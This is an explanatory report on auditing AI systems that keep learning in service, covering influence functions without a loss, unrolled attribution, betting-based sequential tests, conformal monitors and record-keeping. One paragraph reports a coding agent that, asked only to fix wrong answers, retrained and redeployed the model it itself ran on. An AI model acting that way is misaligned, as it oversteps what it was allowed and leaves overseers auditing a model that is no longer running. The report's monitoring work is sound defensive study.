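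The derivation is short. Let L̄(w) be the average loss over N training examples, and let w* be the weights that minimize it. At the minimum the gradient is zero:

∇L̄(w*) = 0.

Now give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimizes L̄(w) + ε L(z, w). The minimum moves to a new point w(ε), where

∇L̄(w(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, w(ε)) = 0.

Differentiate with respect to ε and set ε to zero. The first term becomes H dw/dε, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L̄ at w*. The second becomes ∇L(z, w*). Therefore

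dw/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, w*).

Removing the example corresponds to ε = −1/N. To find the effect on a measurable quantity, such as the confidence of one prediction, the auditor multiplies the shift in the weights by the gradient of that quantity.

In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) list three assumptions behind influence functions that they call unrealistic for neural networks: a best set of weights exists, there is only one, and training has reached it. The formula also doesn't account for when an example appeared during training.

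The loss has only one job in the derivation, which is to supply an equation that the final weights satisfy. A local rule supplies such an equation directly. Let f(w, z) be the update that input z causes at weights w, and let F(w) be the average of f over the inputs. At a resting point the updates cancel on average, so F(w*) = 0. If one input gets extra weight ε, the resting point moves to where

F(w(ε)) + ε f(w(ε), z) = 0,

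and differentiating as before gives

dw/dε = −J⁻¹ f(w*, z),

where J is the matrix of partial derivatives of F at w*. For plain gradient descent, f is −∇L and J is −H, which gives back the usual formula. Otherwise no loss is involved anywhere.

Statisticians have known this general form for a long time. *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues, 2018) derives it for any estimate that solves an averaged equation, such as one that minimizes a loss. The main conditions are that each term is smooth and the matrix is invertible. The paper also bounds the approximation error using constants that can be calculated from the data. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020) adds that the influence scores of all the data points sum to zero, because the updates at a resting point average to zero. If the scores from a log of recent inputs clearly do not sum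 to zero, an auditor can conclude that the system was not at rest and the formula does not apply.

For the two-sensor unit the numbers are easy to check. While the beam is mainly stretching, C = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], the unit rests at (0.7071, 0.7071), and

J = [[−4, −2], [−2, −4]].

The input (1, 0) causes the update f = (0.354, −0.354), so −J⁻¹f = (0.177, −0.177). If the log gains one such reading for every hundred it already holds, the formula predicts new resting weights of (0.7089, 0.7053). Recalculating the covariance and its leading eigenvector gives the same weights to four decimal places.

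This unit has a hidden objective, so it doesn't prove that the formula works without one. The pair of learners with opposing payoffs is a better case. With decay added, each weight changes by

f₁ = w₂ − 0.1w₁ + z₁
f₂ = −w₁ − 0.1w₂ + z₂,

where z₁ and z₂ are inputs that average zero. The matrix J is [[−0.1, 1], [−1, −0.1]], which is not symmetric, so the rule is not the gradient of anything. An input that pushes only the first weight has f = (1, 0) at the resting point. The formula gives a shift of (0.10, −0.99). Almost the entire effect lands on the weight that the input never touched, and an auditor who looked only at the direct update would blame the wrong learner.

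Something similar happens in generative adversarial networks. One network, the generator, makes images, and another, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones. Training images go only into the discriminator, but they still affect the generator. *Influence Estimation for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) replaced the Hessian with the non-symmetric matrix J to capture this effect. *Data Cleansing for GANs* (Terashita, Ohashi and Hara, 2025) developed the method further and used it to find harmful training images. Removing them improved the generator. Both networks learned by gradient descent, so these experiments support the use of a non-symmetric J but do not test local rules.

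The algebra only requires J to be invertible, but the interpretation also requires that the resting point be stable, meaning that a small push dies away, and that the system has reached it. When the beam's load switches to bending, the old weights are still a resting point, but an unstable one. The same input (1, 0) still causes the update (0.354, −0.354), but the formula now gives (−0.177, 0.177), which has the opposite sign. The formula correctly locates the shifted resting point, but the unit is moving somewhere else. An auditor who relied on the formula would conclude that the input had held back the change it helped to start.

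So the missing loss does not defeat influence functions. In service, they fail because they assume that learning has settled.

### Following one input through a system that is still learning

A method that researchers call unrolled differentiation does without that assumption. It follows a small change forward, one update at a time. Write the rule as

w_{t+1} = w_t + η f(w_t, x_t),

where η is the learning rate. Let d_t be the change in the weights at step t for each unit of extra weight on the input at step k. That input changes the next weights directly, and every later update passes the change on:

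d_{k+1} = η f(w_k, x_k)
d_{t+1} = (I + η J_t) d_t for every later step t.

I is the identity matrix, and J_t holds the partial derivatives of f at the weights and input of step t. The auditor adds η f each time the input comes up again.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) gives this recursion for gradient descent and proves, under certain assumptions, that influence functions emerge from it when training runs long enough. To see why in a simplified version, suppose J_t is a constant J, f is also constant, and the extra weight applies at every step. Then d stops changing when ηJd + ηf = 0, so d = −J⁻¹f.

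On the beam, at a learning rate of 0.01, one reading of (1, 0) moves the weights by (0.0035, −0.0035). If the beam keeps stretching, this change shrinks by about 2% per input, and 13% of it is left after a hundred inputs. If the beam has just begun to bend, the change grows by about 2% per input and is seven times as large after a hundred inputs, at roughly (0.026, −0.026). The effect of a single input therefore fades in a settled learner but can grow in one that is in transition. How far back in the log an auditor needs to look after an incident depends on how stable the system was at the time.

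The recursion needs more records than an audit of a finished model:

- the update code, with the learning rate and any rounding or limits on the weights
- a snapshot from before the input in question
- every later signal that the rule used, in order, including broadcast rewards and random numbers
- the weights at each step, if the auditor cannot recompute them exactly

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes stronger audit access as bringing the auditor closer to being able to rebuild a system from scratch. To rebuild a system that keeps learning while in use, the auditor needs its inputs as well as its weights and code.

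The calculation can run forward or backward. Mlodozeniec and colleagues carry d forward alongside the weights, so memory use does not grow with the length of the run, but each suspect input needs its own calculation. Terashita and colleagues work backward from the quantity of interest, so one pass scores all the inputs, but their algorithm stores the weights at every step. According to Bae and colleagues, the largest model anyone had used exact unrolling on by 2024 had 300,000 parameters.

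Bae and colleagues propose an approximation that needs less computation. They divide the path into segments, treat the statistics as constant within each one, and use a few saved snapshots (six in their experiments). Their method predicted the effect of retraining without certain data better than earlier methods did, especially for models that had not converged. The beam would divide naturally into a stretching segment and a bending one. However, to keep the calculation stable, their practical version replaces the Hessian with an approximation that has no negative eigenvalues. An example's effect can then only persist or fade, so the method would miss the sevenfold growth on the bending beam. A version for local rules would have to estimate J itself and allow for growth.

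Even the exact recursion is only a linear approximation. Terashita and colleagues show that the bound on its error can grow exponentially with the number of steps if some updates amplify small differences. Chance also matters, because the same data in a different order can lead to different weights. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a data point whose removal barely changed the average prediction but greatly widened the spread between training runs. An auditor who recalculates only one recorded path would miss this change in spread.

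#### When the outputs shape the next inputs

A pricing algorithm affects what its customers and competitors do next, whereas a strain gauge doesn't affect the beam it measures. If one input had been different, the algorithm would have set other prices and received different data afterward. Changing that input and recalculating with the other recorded inputs misses this effect.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, add it for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions. In simplified form, their recursion is

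d_{t+1} = A_t d_t + B_t d_s.

A_t has the same role as I + ηJ_t. The vector d_s is the change in the weights at the time the program began collecting the current batch of data, and B_t describes how that change alters the data and hence the update. An effect can also change sign over time. In a simulated moon-landing task, some samples looked harmful within a single round of training but helped in the long run.

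Researchers disagree about how much the feedback term matters. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) warns that errors from ignoring it may compound exponentially over rounds. Liu and colleagues found that it hardly mattered on two simulated robots. They correlated the predicted effects of removing some of the training data with the effects measured by retraining without it. The correlations were 0.192 and 0.218 with the feedback term, and 0.191 and 0.218 without it. A simpler method that ignores how effects propagate scored 0.055 and 0.138.

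These results only weakly support leaving the term out of an audit. The comparison covered two consecutive rounds of training, which gave errors little time to compound, and even the best correlations are low. Liu and colleagues also prove that the gap stays moderate, but only for a learning rate that falls steadily towards zero, which a system that has to keep adapting cannot use. For pricing algorithms, whose inputs consist largely of reactions to their own outputs, an auditor should assume that feedback matters until a test shows otherwise.

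### Do neuromorphic systems resist every kind of audit?

When Kashif and colleagues argued in February 2026 that neuromorphic systems resist all three kinds of audit access, they relied on more than the fact that the weights keep changing. Microscopic differences between weights can also change the behaviour of the whole network, so experiments are hard to reproduce. They conclude that such systems are harder to freeze, copy or inspect than current regulation presumes, and they set out three gaps:

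| What regulators rely on | Usual assumption | Neuromorphic reality | Gap according to Kashif and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds | More operations mean more capability and more risk | Pulses do the work, with very few conventional operations | The thresholds do not apply |
| Inspectable weights | Weights are static, and auditors can examine shared copies | The chip changes its own weights | Audit and certification become obsolete |
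| Data governance | Training is a separate stage with declared datasets | The system learns continuously from its surroundings | Consent and bias become unclear |

#### Weights and replay

The assessment in the middle row is too pessimistic for digital chips. A digital chip stores each weight as a number in memory, and its maker can usually provide a way to read that number. Kashif and colleagues propose a weight-change ratio as a remedy, but this ratio itself depends on chips that report their own updates. Their case is stronger for analogue hardware, where a weight is a physical quantity, such as a stored charge, that is hard to read or copy precisely.

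An inspection of a learning system's weights is valid only for the moment they are read, because the system keeps changing them. Learning disrupts replay even more, because an auditor needs more records to reproduce a decision. For a fixed model, the approved snapshot and one input are enough. For a learning system, the auditor needs the weights at the moment of the decision, or an earlier snapshot together with the update code and all the inputs since.

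Whether tiny differences ruin a replay depends on the system and can be checked using J. When the beam unit has settled, a small error in the copied weights fades by about 2% per input. During the move from sum to difference, the error grows before it shrinks. If the starting tilt is one part in a hundred, an error in that tilt becomes about 50 times as large by the halfway point, then shrinks as the unit approaches its new resting place, so a copying error of one in a million would never exceed about fifty in a million. A large network may well have directions in which errors keep growing, and the warning of Kashif and colleagues would then be right, but this has to be calculated or measured for each system.

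Snapshots of a model's weights can also become outdated on ordinary hardware. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, describes a coding agent that received a routine request to fix wrong answers from an application. The same language model powered both the agent and the application. The agent had access to the weights, the training tools and the means of deployment, and it retrained the model and replaced it for both uses, although nobody had told it to train anything. An auditor with an exact copy of the approved weights would have been examining a model that was no longer running. Gradient descent had produced both versions, so a snapshot can become outdated even when the system uses no local learning rule.

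#### Data records

The argument for a gap in data governance is the strongest of the three. A dataset description covers what the developers collected before release, how they collected it and who labelled it. A system that learns after release keeps adding to its training data, and the people near its sensors may not know they are contributing. Kashif and colleagues think this makes auditing the data virtually impossible.

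If a learning rule's formula is known, an auditor can use it to work out which summary of the inputs to request. Under Oja's rule, for example, the average weight change depends on the inputs only through their covariance matrix. For two sensors, this matrix consists of three distinct numbers, which the chip could update continuously without storing raw readings. A rule that responds to the timing of pulses would need timing statistics instead. Such summaries can show that the inputs have changed and where the weights are likely to go, but not whether people agreed to the use of their data or which of them the system treats badly.

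#### Compute thresholds and the NorthPole figures

A compute threshold classes a model as risky if its training used more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10²⁵, and the United States' 2023 executive order set it at 10²⁶. A system that keeps learning while in use never finishes training, so its count is never final. This makes little difference in practice, because a chip that updates a million connections a thousand times a second, with four operations per update, would need about 80 million years to reach the European threshold.

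Kashif and colleagues are right that the threshold would not cover such a chip. It would not cover a conventional heart monitor either, because it is meant to identify the largest general-purpose models, not to test whether small devices are safe.

Their numerical evidence comes from the language-model test on IBM's NorthPole. Sixteen cards produced 28,356 tokens (pieces of text) per second. They produced about 73 times as many tokens per unit of energy as an Nvidia H100 in its lowest-latency setting. In that comparison, the H100 handled one request at a time and NorthPole handled 28. Neither machine was learning, so the figures show that a chip can produce text with much less energy, not that on-chip learning evades a limit on training. Kashif and colleagues also suggest that regulators could require published figures for the energy each edge-class chip (one that runs models on the device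 itself) uses per inference. Those figures wouldn't measure learning either, since a chip could use very little energy per inference however its weights changed.

### The methods compared

| Method | What it assumes | What breaks it | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test score | Somebody knows the right answers, and the tested system is the one in use | Change in service; without a central supervisor, answers also cost more to obtain | Dated tests on copies, repeated at a pace that suits the rule |
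| Training-loss curve | Training reduces one score | No global loss | A curve of the hidden objective, where one exists |
| Influence function | A loss exists, and training has reached its minimum | No global loss breaks the usual formula; change in service breaks the general one too | −J⁻¹f at a stable resting point; step-by-step propagation elsewhere |
| Gradient-based explanation | The output changes smoothly with the input, and the weights stay fixed | Change in service; pulses are a separate obstacle | An explanation of one snapshot |
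| Weight inspection | The auditor can read the weights, and they stay as they were | Change in service | A dated reading, which the update rule can extend forward |
| Replay from a snapshot | The approved snapshot and the input determine the output | Change in service | Replay with the update code and all later inputs |
| Dataset documentation | The training data are complete at release | Change in service; without a central supervisor, there may be no labels to describe | A description of the initial data, plus running statistics chosen to suit the rule |
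| Compute threshold | Training ends, and more of it means more capability | Change in service, though small devices fall far below the limit anyway | A way to pick out very large models |

A manufacturer can remove the most common entry in the third column by switching learning off. If it trains a network by a local rule at the factory and fixes the weights before shipping the chip, an auditor can test, inspect and replay the network much like any other. The factory's inputs are a finite dataset that somebody can document. The loss curve may still be missing, but the auditor can compute influence scores from −J⁻¹f if learning had settled before the weights were fixed, and from the recorded training path if it had not. The claim that neuromorphic systems resist all three kinds of audit therefore does not hold for such a chip, even though its training rule was entirely local.

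Freezing the weights doesn't help a buyer who chose the chip because it adapts. If the beam unit had stopped learning before the bending began, it would still report the load along the beam, but a heart monitor with frozen weights might stop recognizing its patient's normal rhythm as that rhythm changes with age.

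## Setting a criterion without a loss and testing it as the system changes

If the weights stay free to move, the auditor needs a condition that a healthy learner can go on meeting as it adapts. Such a condition doesn't have to involve a loss. An auditor can limit what the system does, the values inside it, or its distance from the reference version. (For programs that earn payoffs, the auditor can also limit regret, the gain a learner missed by not acting differently.)

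### Behaviour, internal state and distance

An auditor could reasonably require the two-sensor unit's response to the test input (1, 1) to have a magnitude of at least 1.2. That response is w₁ + w₂, so the auditor can calculate it from the weights without presenting the input. It is 1.41 while the beam mainly stretches and falls to 0 once the unit has adapted to bending. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a starting tilt of one part in a hundred, it drops below 1.2 about 207 inputs after the bending begins.

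The response of a unit that keeps learning also fluctuates, and a brief dip may be harmless. Signal temporal logic, a language for conditions over time, lets an auditor write down how long a dip may last. Its operator G means "always" and F means "at some point", each within a stated window. With r for the response to the test input, one suitable condition is

G_[0,10000] F_[0,50] (|r| ≥ 1.2).

The response must not stay below 1.2 for more than 50 inputs in a row, starting from any of the next 10,000 inputs. To calculate the formula's margin, the auditor finds the highest value of |r| − 1.2 in each window, which consists of one of those 10,000 inputs and the 50 after it, and then takes the lowest of these values. The margin is about 0.21 for the settled unit, and a shrinking margin gives a warning before any violation.

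A bound on internal state might require the length of w to stay between 0.9 and 1.1. A chip can check this with little computation, and the check would catch the runaway weights of a plain Hebbian unit. It would miss the failure on the beam, because the length stays close to 1 while w changes from the sum to the difference.

Distance from the reference version does catch that failure. As long as w has length 1 and keeps its sign, a maximum distance of 0.55 is the same condition as a minimum response of 1.2. But distance between weights is a crude measure. Two identical units that settled on opposite signs are 2 apart, although an installer could use either. In a large network, a small change in the weights can alter a decision, and larger changes can cancel out. This is a reason to compare behaviour instead, as *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) does.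 Any distance limit also penalizes useful adaptation. The reference has to stay fixed, because a series of small approved changes can add up to a large one.

### Checking the direction of an update

These conditions concern the learner's current state. An auditor can also check the direction in which it is changing, by choosing a measure m and testing whether an update raises it. A small update Δw raises m if ∇m · Δw is positive and lowers it if ∇m · Δw is negative. If m is the response w₁ + w₂, the gradient is (1, 1), so the auditor adds the two components of the update and checks the sign of the sum.

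Halfway from sum to difference, the unit's weights are near (1, 0). While the beam bends, the average update there is 0.01 × (0, −1), so the response falls by 0.01 per input. If the beam went back to stretching, the average update at the same weights would be 0.01 × (0, 1), and the response would recover at the same speed. The response is 1 in both cases, so only the direction of the average update shows whether the unit is declining or recovering.

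Single updates are much less informative. At (1, 0) the update is the rate times (0, x₁x₂), which lowers the response whenever the two gauges have opposite signs. If the readings are normally distributed, this happens for two thirds of inputs while the beam bends and one third while it stretches. Banning every update that lowers the response would therefore reject a third of the steps of a unit that is recovering. The auditor has to average over many updates or compare the share of such updates with the share expected in healthy operation. The check is also weakest near the approved weights, because the response there is already as large as weights of length 1 allow and every update is at right angles to (1, 1).

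### Two true answers about COMPAS

All of this assumes that somebody has picked the right thing to measure. Vadlamani and colleagues show how much depends on that choice, using the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants, meaning that it flagged a larger share of those who did not reoffend. The developer, Northpointe, replied that COMPAS was calibrated across groups, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same risk whatever the defendant's race. Vadlamani and colleagues reproduce an analysis in which a single auditing tool supports both sides. It finds a violation under the false positive rate, but supports Northpointe under the false discovery rate, which is the share of flagged people who did not reoffend.

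Both can be right, as a hypothetical example shows. In one group of 100 people, 50 reoffend, and the tool flags 50, of whom 40 reoffend. In another group of 100, 20 reoffend, and the tool flags 20, of whom 16 reoffend. The false discovery rate is 20% in both groups, because one in five flagged people does not reoffend. But the false positive rate is 20% in the first group, where the tool wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people who do not reoffend, and 5% in the second, where it wrongly flags 4 of 80. More data would not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about which error rate matters.

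A smaller version of the same dispute arises with the beam. An engineer who bought the unit to measure load along the beam will say that it failed, while its designer can answer that it learned correctly throughout. Requiring a minimum response of 1.2 means judging the unit by the engineer's standard.

Regulators sometimes settle such questions in advance. Under the four-fifths rule in American employment guidelines, which Vadlamani and colleagues cite, a group's selection rate is a sign of discrimination if it falls below four fifths of the highest group's rate. They find nothing as definite for AI safety, where much work assumes that people will recognize unsafe behaviour when they see it. They expect that each field will need its own workable definition. Where no rule exists, the auditor should at least fix the criterion before looking at the data, because anyone who chooses it afterwards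 can choose one that the system passes.

### A betting test for a 5% limit

Suppose the criterion allows occasional dips, with at most a 5% chance of a response below 1.2 at each check. The auditor wants to look at the results after every check and stop as soon as there is strong evidence of a violation. Ordinary significance tests don't allow this, because anyone who keeps checking a fluctuating result will eventually see an extreme one by chance.

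A betting test does allow it. The auditor starts with evidence of 1 and bets against the criterion at each check. A violation multiplies the evidence by 4.8, and a clean result multiplies it by 0.8. If violations occur 5% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 4.8 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 1, so the bet is fair. If they are rarer, the auditor loses on average. The auditor raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 20.

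The chance that this ever happens while the criterion holds is at most 5%, and the proof is short. Let E_t be the evidence after t checks and p_t the chance of a violation at check t, given everything that happened before it. The average of E_t, given that past, is

(4.8 p_t + 0.8 (1 − p_t)) E_{t−1} = (0.8 + 4 p_t) E_{t−1},

which is no more than E_{t−1} whenever p_t is at most 0.05. Now let the auditor stop betting once the alarm goes off and leave the evidence where it is. The evidence still cannot rise on average, so its mean after any number of checks is at most 1. Let A be the probability of an alarm by then. The evidence is at least 20 when there has been an alarm and is never negative otherwise, so its mean is at least 20A. Hence 20A ≤ 1, and A is at most 5%. The number of checks dropped out of the argument, so the bound covers the whole service life. Statisticians call this result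 Ville's inequality.

The proof does not require the system to stay the same or the checks to be independent. It holds even if the weights change in response to the auditor's own queries, as long as the chance of a violation at the next check is at most 5%. In *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) prove the corresponding result for gaps between groups of people when the model, the population or both change, using the same test. In one experiment, they ran a fair model for 400 steps, then replaced it with an unfair one, and compared the betting test with a permutation test, which shuffles the data as though order did not matter. Even with a correction for repeated looks, the permutation test raised enough false alarms to exceed the maximum rate they had set, while the betting test stayed within it.

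However, the condition on p_t is stricter than a 5% limit on the long-run rate of violations. A learner that drifts below 1.2 tends to stay there, so violations come in clusters. If they fill 10 checks in a row out of every 200, the long-run rate is exactly 5%, but within a cluster the next check is almost certain to be a violation. Starting from 1, two violations in a row are enough for an alarm. One remedy is to divide the service life into long windows and check at one random moment in each. The chance of a violation then equals the expected share of the window that the unit spends below 1.2, and short dips average out.

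#### How much to stake

The multipliers 4.8 and 0.8 come from the formula 1 + λ(v − 0.05), where v is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and the stake λ is 4. Any stake between 0 and 20 gives a valid test, but the stake determines which failures it can detect. Because the evidence multiplies, its typical growth depends on the average logarithm of the multiplier. At a violation rate of 20% this is

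0.2 ln 4.8 + 0.8 ln 0.8 ≈ 0.135.

Dividing ln 20, which is about 3.0, by 0.135 gives an alarm after about 22 checks.

At a rate of 10%, twice the limit, the same average is −0.044. The evidence shrinks by about 4% per check, and the test will probably never detect the failure. With a stake of 1, and so multipliers of 1.95 and 0.95, the test detects it in about 145 checks. At a rate of 20%, the smaller stake needs about 32 checks, compared with 22 for the larger one.

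An auditor who doesn't know the violation rate can put half the starting evidence on each stake and add the results. At worst, one half has to grow to 40 on its own, which takes about 5 extra checks at a rate of 20% and 34 at 10%. Chugg and colleagues instead adjust the stake after every observation, which is valid because they use only past results. Their bound on the average waiting time grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap they are trying to detect, and *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) quotes the same order for a single stream. Small excesses over a limit therefore take many observations to prove, and the absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the criterion holds.

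### Failures that come late

This test becomes slower to detect a problem after a long run of clean checks. After 100 clean checks, the evidence has fallen to 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the violation rate then jumps to 20%, the alarm takes about 187 checks, because the evidence must first recover from that fall. This is a serious defect when a learner may work well for months before its surroundings change.

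The usual cure is to start a new game at every check and add up the evidence from all of them. This sum, known as the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, needs only one stored number:

M_t = (1 + M_{t−1}) × multiplier, starting from M₀ = 0.

During a long clean stretch, the sum settles at 4 instead of shrinking towards zero. But each new game adds a unit of evidence, so the sum can rise by up to 1 per check on average even when nothing is wrong, and the 5% bound no longer holds. An alarm at 20 guarantees only that the average wait for a false alarm is at least 20 checks. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of this guarantee. After a long clean stretch, a single violation takes the sum from 4 to 24 and sets off the alarm, although the criterion allows one violation in twenty.

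A higher threshold restores some protection. With a threshold of 10,000, a device that runs one check a minute would raise a false alarm no more than about once a week on average. The auditor can also keep the original 5% bound by dividing the starting evidence among the games instead of giving each a full unit. If the game that starts at check j gets a share of 1/(j(j + 1)), the shares add up to 1, and the earlier proof applies to the total. Later games start with less evidence and so take longer to raise an alarm, but the delay grows slowly. Even after a million clean checks, a 20% violation rate would lead to an alarm in about 230 checks.

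| Test | Guarantee while the criterion holds | Approximate wait at a 20% violation rate after 100 clean checks |
|---|---|---|
| One game, alarm at 20 | At most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm | 187 checks |
| Games that share one unit, alarm at 20 | The same | 90 checks |
| A full unit for every game, alarm at 20 | At least 20 checks on average before a false alarm | 5 checks |
| A full unit for every game, alarm at 10,000 | At least 10,000 checks on average before a false alarm | 68 checks or slightly fewer |

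Sharing one unit across the games suits an audit where an alarm would lead to a recall or legal dispute. Giving every game a full unit, with a high threshold, suits routine monitoring, where somebody can investigate a false alarm and restart the test.

### Conformal test martingales

Unlike the tests described so far, a conformal test martingale doesn't need a limit such as 5%, because it tests whether the data have changed at all. *Betting on Moments* (2026) divides such a test into a nonconformity measure, which scores how strange an observation is, and a betting strategy.

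*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which ranks the newest score among the earlier ones. The p-value is the share of scores at least as large as the newest, with ties broken at random, so a very strange observation has a p-value near 0. If the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and nobody can predict the next one. The auditor then bets on the p-values, for example by multiplying the evidence by 1.5 − p, which averages 1 under an even spread and exceeds 1 when p is below 0.5. As before, if the data are exchangeable, the chance that the evidence ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

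On the beam, the difference between the gauges is a good score because its variance rises from 2 when the beam stretches to 6 when it bends. With normally distributed readings and a long record to compare against, the average p-value drops from a half to a third. A game that starts when the bending starts reaches 20 in about 27 inputs, long before the response falls below 1.2 at around input 207. But if the score is the size of the first gauge's reading, the test cannot detect the change, because that gauge's variance is 2 before and after.

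Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues address this problem by letting the bettor revise the score as data arrive. To keep the game fair, the bettor subtracts the score's average over a separate calibration set, which the bettor may not use when designing the score. The guarantee on false alarms is exact only in the limit of a large calibration set, though 30 examples were enough to control them in the experiments. On three collections of text and images, including records from an AI system that writes clinical notes, the adaptive monitors detected changes faster than fixed ones at the same false-alarm rate.

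These tests have a more basic limitation when the audited system is still learning. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) uses conformal test martingales to decide when a fixed model needs retraining, where a change in the data is unwelcome. A system that learns in service is supposed to respond to such changes, and its outputs will stop being exchangeable even when it responds well. Prinster and colleagues note that the standard test raises alarms about harmless shifts. Their example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An influx of young adults is harmless because the training data cover them well, but an influx of much older patients may not be. A new microbe that severely affects children is a harmful shift.

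The weighted version of the conformal test gives more weight to past scores from cases that resemble the new inputs, so a mild change in the inputs doesn't raise an alarm. A second, unweighted test uses only the inputs. If the weighted test raises an alarm and the second test doesn't, the relation between inputs and correct answers has probably changed. This helps with changes in the patients, but it doesn't cover changes that the learner makes to itself. The usual score is also the size of the prediction error, which can't be calculated without correct answers. For a local learner, a conformal test works best on the inputs, as a signal to bring forward the next check of the written criterion.

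### Choosing test cases as the audit goes along

When each check is expensive, an auditor wants to focus on where the system seems weakest. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) work out what such a deliberately biased search can prove. They set up two opposing hypotheses. The first is that every subgroup above a minimum size, such as 5% of all cases, meets a target accuracy. The second is that the auditor's search will find a subgroup that misses the target. Strong evidence against the first means that the system has a failure, while strong evidence against the second means that it has passed this particular audit.

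Each bet is a likelihood ratio, the probability of a result under a suspected failure rate divided by its probability at the permitted rate. The multipliers 4.8 and 0.8 come from a suspected violation rate of 24% and a permitted rate of 5%. In the most elaborate version, the auditor keeps revising the suspected rate and splits the starting evidence among games that begin at different times, in case the search takes time to find a weak spot.

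A pass takes longer to establish than a failure. The auditor must set a search budget in advance. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully reject the auditor's hypothesis before that budget runs out, because the next case might still reveal a failure. A pass means little if the search was weak, and it supports a claim about the whole system only if the search strategy is certain to find a failure eventually whenever one exists.

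The first experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions. The researchers simulated the model's answers, giving it poor accuracy in chemistry and at least 85% in biology and physics. An auditor who already knew the weak spot could prove the failure in 15 to 25 questions. Among auditors who had to find it, the most elaborate version detected it most often. Strategies fixed in advance frequently passed the faulty system. In the second experiment, a language model extracted facts about patients' circumstances from 81 clinical notes in 28 categories. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall but only 58% in the worst category, and 11 categories fell below the 83% target. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories and again needed fewer cases than any other auditor except one who knew in advance where to look.

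Neither experiment involved a system that changed during the audit, and the method assumes that the scores for a given kind of case always follow the same distribution. The betting argument, however, assumes only that the chance of a correct answer stays at or above the target at each step, so if the learner changes, a proof of failure still shows that a subgroup fell below the target at some point during the audit. A pass doesn't show that every subgroup still meets the target, since one that did well early on may have deteriorated before the audit ended. The auditor can run the whole search on a frozen copy, but the pass then applies only to that copy.

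### When correct answers come late or never

The limit on the beam unit avoids this problem because the auditor supplies the test input and knows what the response should be. Such test cases are the best option wherever someone can construct them. Otherwise the auditor may have to wait for the outcome, as a bank waits to learn whether a borrower repays.

Late answers don't invalidate a betting test if the auditor fixes each stake before seeing the answer and settles the bets in the order the system made its decisions. Settling them as answers arrive is risky because bad outcomes are often known sooner. A borrower can default within three months, but a five-year loan takes five years to repay in full, so the early answers would be mostly defaults. Even when the bets are settled in the right order, an alarm applies to the learner as it was when it made those decisions. If answers are expensive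 but not late, the auditor can buy them for a random sample. With one decision in ten labelled, the 22 checks needed at a 20% violation rate would take about 220 decisions.

When the correct answers are never available, auditors have to use substitutes for accuracy. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 studies, report that shifts in the inputs and predictions are common substitutes. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, go further and derive a lower bound on the error rate of models that update themselves on unlabelled data.

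Their method treats an answer as suspect when the model's confidence in it falls below a threshold. In a simplified form, the error rate equals the share of suspect answers, minus the share that are suspect but right, plus the share that are confident but wrong. At approval, the auditor has labelled data and can measure the share that are suspect but right. If that share has not since grown by more than the share that are confident but wrong, then

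error rate today ≥ share suspect today − share suspect but right at approval.

If 8% of answers at approval were suspect but right, and 30% of answers are suspect today, at least 22% of today's answers are wrong. Adaptation can change a model's overall confidence, so Schirmer and colleagues use the original labelled data to reset the threshold for every new version.

In their experiments, the alarm stayed silent on unchanged images and went off within 25 steps under heavy image noise, for every adaptation method they tried in that comparison. They also set the learning rate so high that the model collapsed and gave the same answer to every image. The monitor detected this too, which was not guaranteed because it relies on the model's own confidence. But confidence was unreliable for models that adapt only their last layer, and the alarm failed under severe shifts until they replaced confidence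 with a different measure.

The method has two weaknesses that matter for a long audit. First, its criterion uses the average error since deployment, so low error early on can hide a later rise. Suppose a model's error rate is 5% for 1,000 steps and 25% after that. Even if the auditor can measure errors perfectly, the average doesn't pass 10% until about 333 steps after the change. Second, nobody can verify the central assumption about suspect answers without the labels that the method is meant to replace, as Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge.

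The models in these experiments produced a confidence value, but the beam unit does not. The variance of its output recovers after the shift, so an auditor with no test load and no access to the weights could not detect the failure from that variance.

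## Recording and reading a system that keeps changing

A record of the beam unit's weights would have shown the failure, which was not visible in its output variance. In a larger system, the auditor may also need to reconstruct the state that led to a disputed decision, and that state may have lasted only a few seconds.

### What to record

An auditor can rebuild a past state by replaying the system from an earlier snapshot, which requires the update code, every input since then and any random numbers the system used. Alternatively, the auditor can start from the snapshot and apply a log of update events, each of which gives a time, a connection and its new weight. This method doesn't require the inputs or the code, but the log doesn't show why a weight changed.

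Keeping both allows a stronger check. Replaying Monday's inputs from Monday's snapshot should produce Tuesday's snapshot exactly. If it doesn't, something other than the approved rule and the recorded inputs has changed the weights, such as a hardware fault or an intruder. Comparing Tuesday's weights with the reference version cannot reveal this, because a learner's weights are supposed to move. (The same records let an auditor trace the influence of one input along the learning path.)

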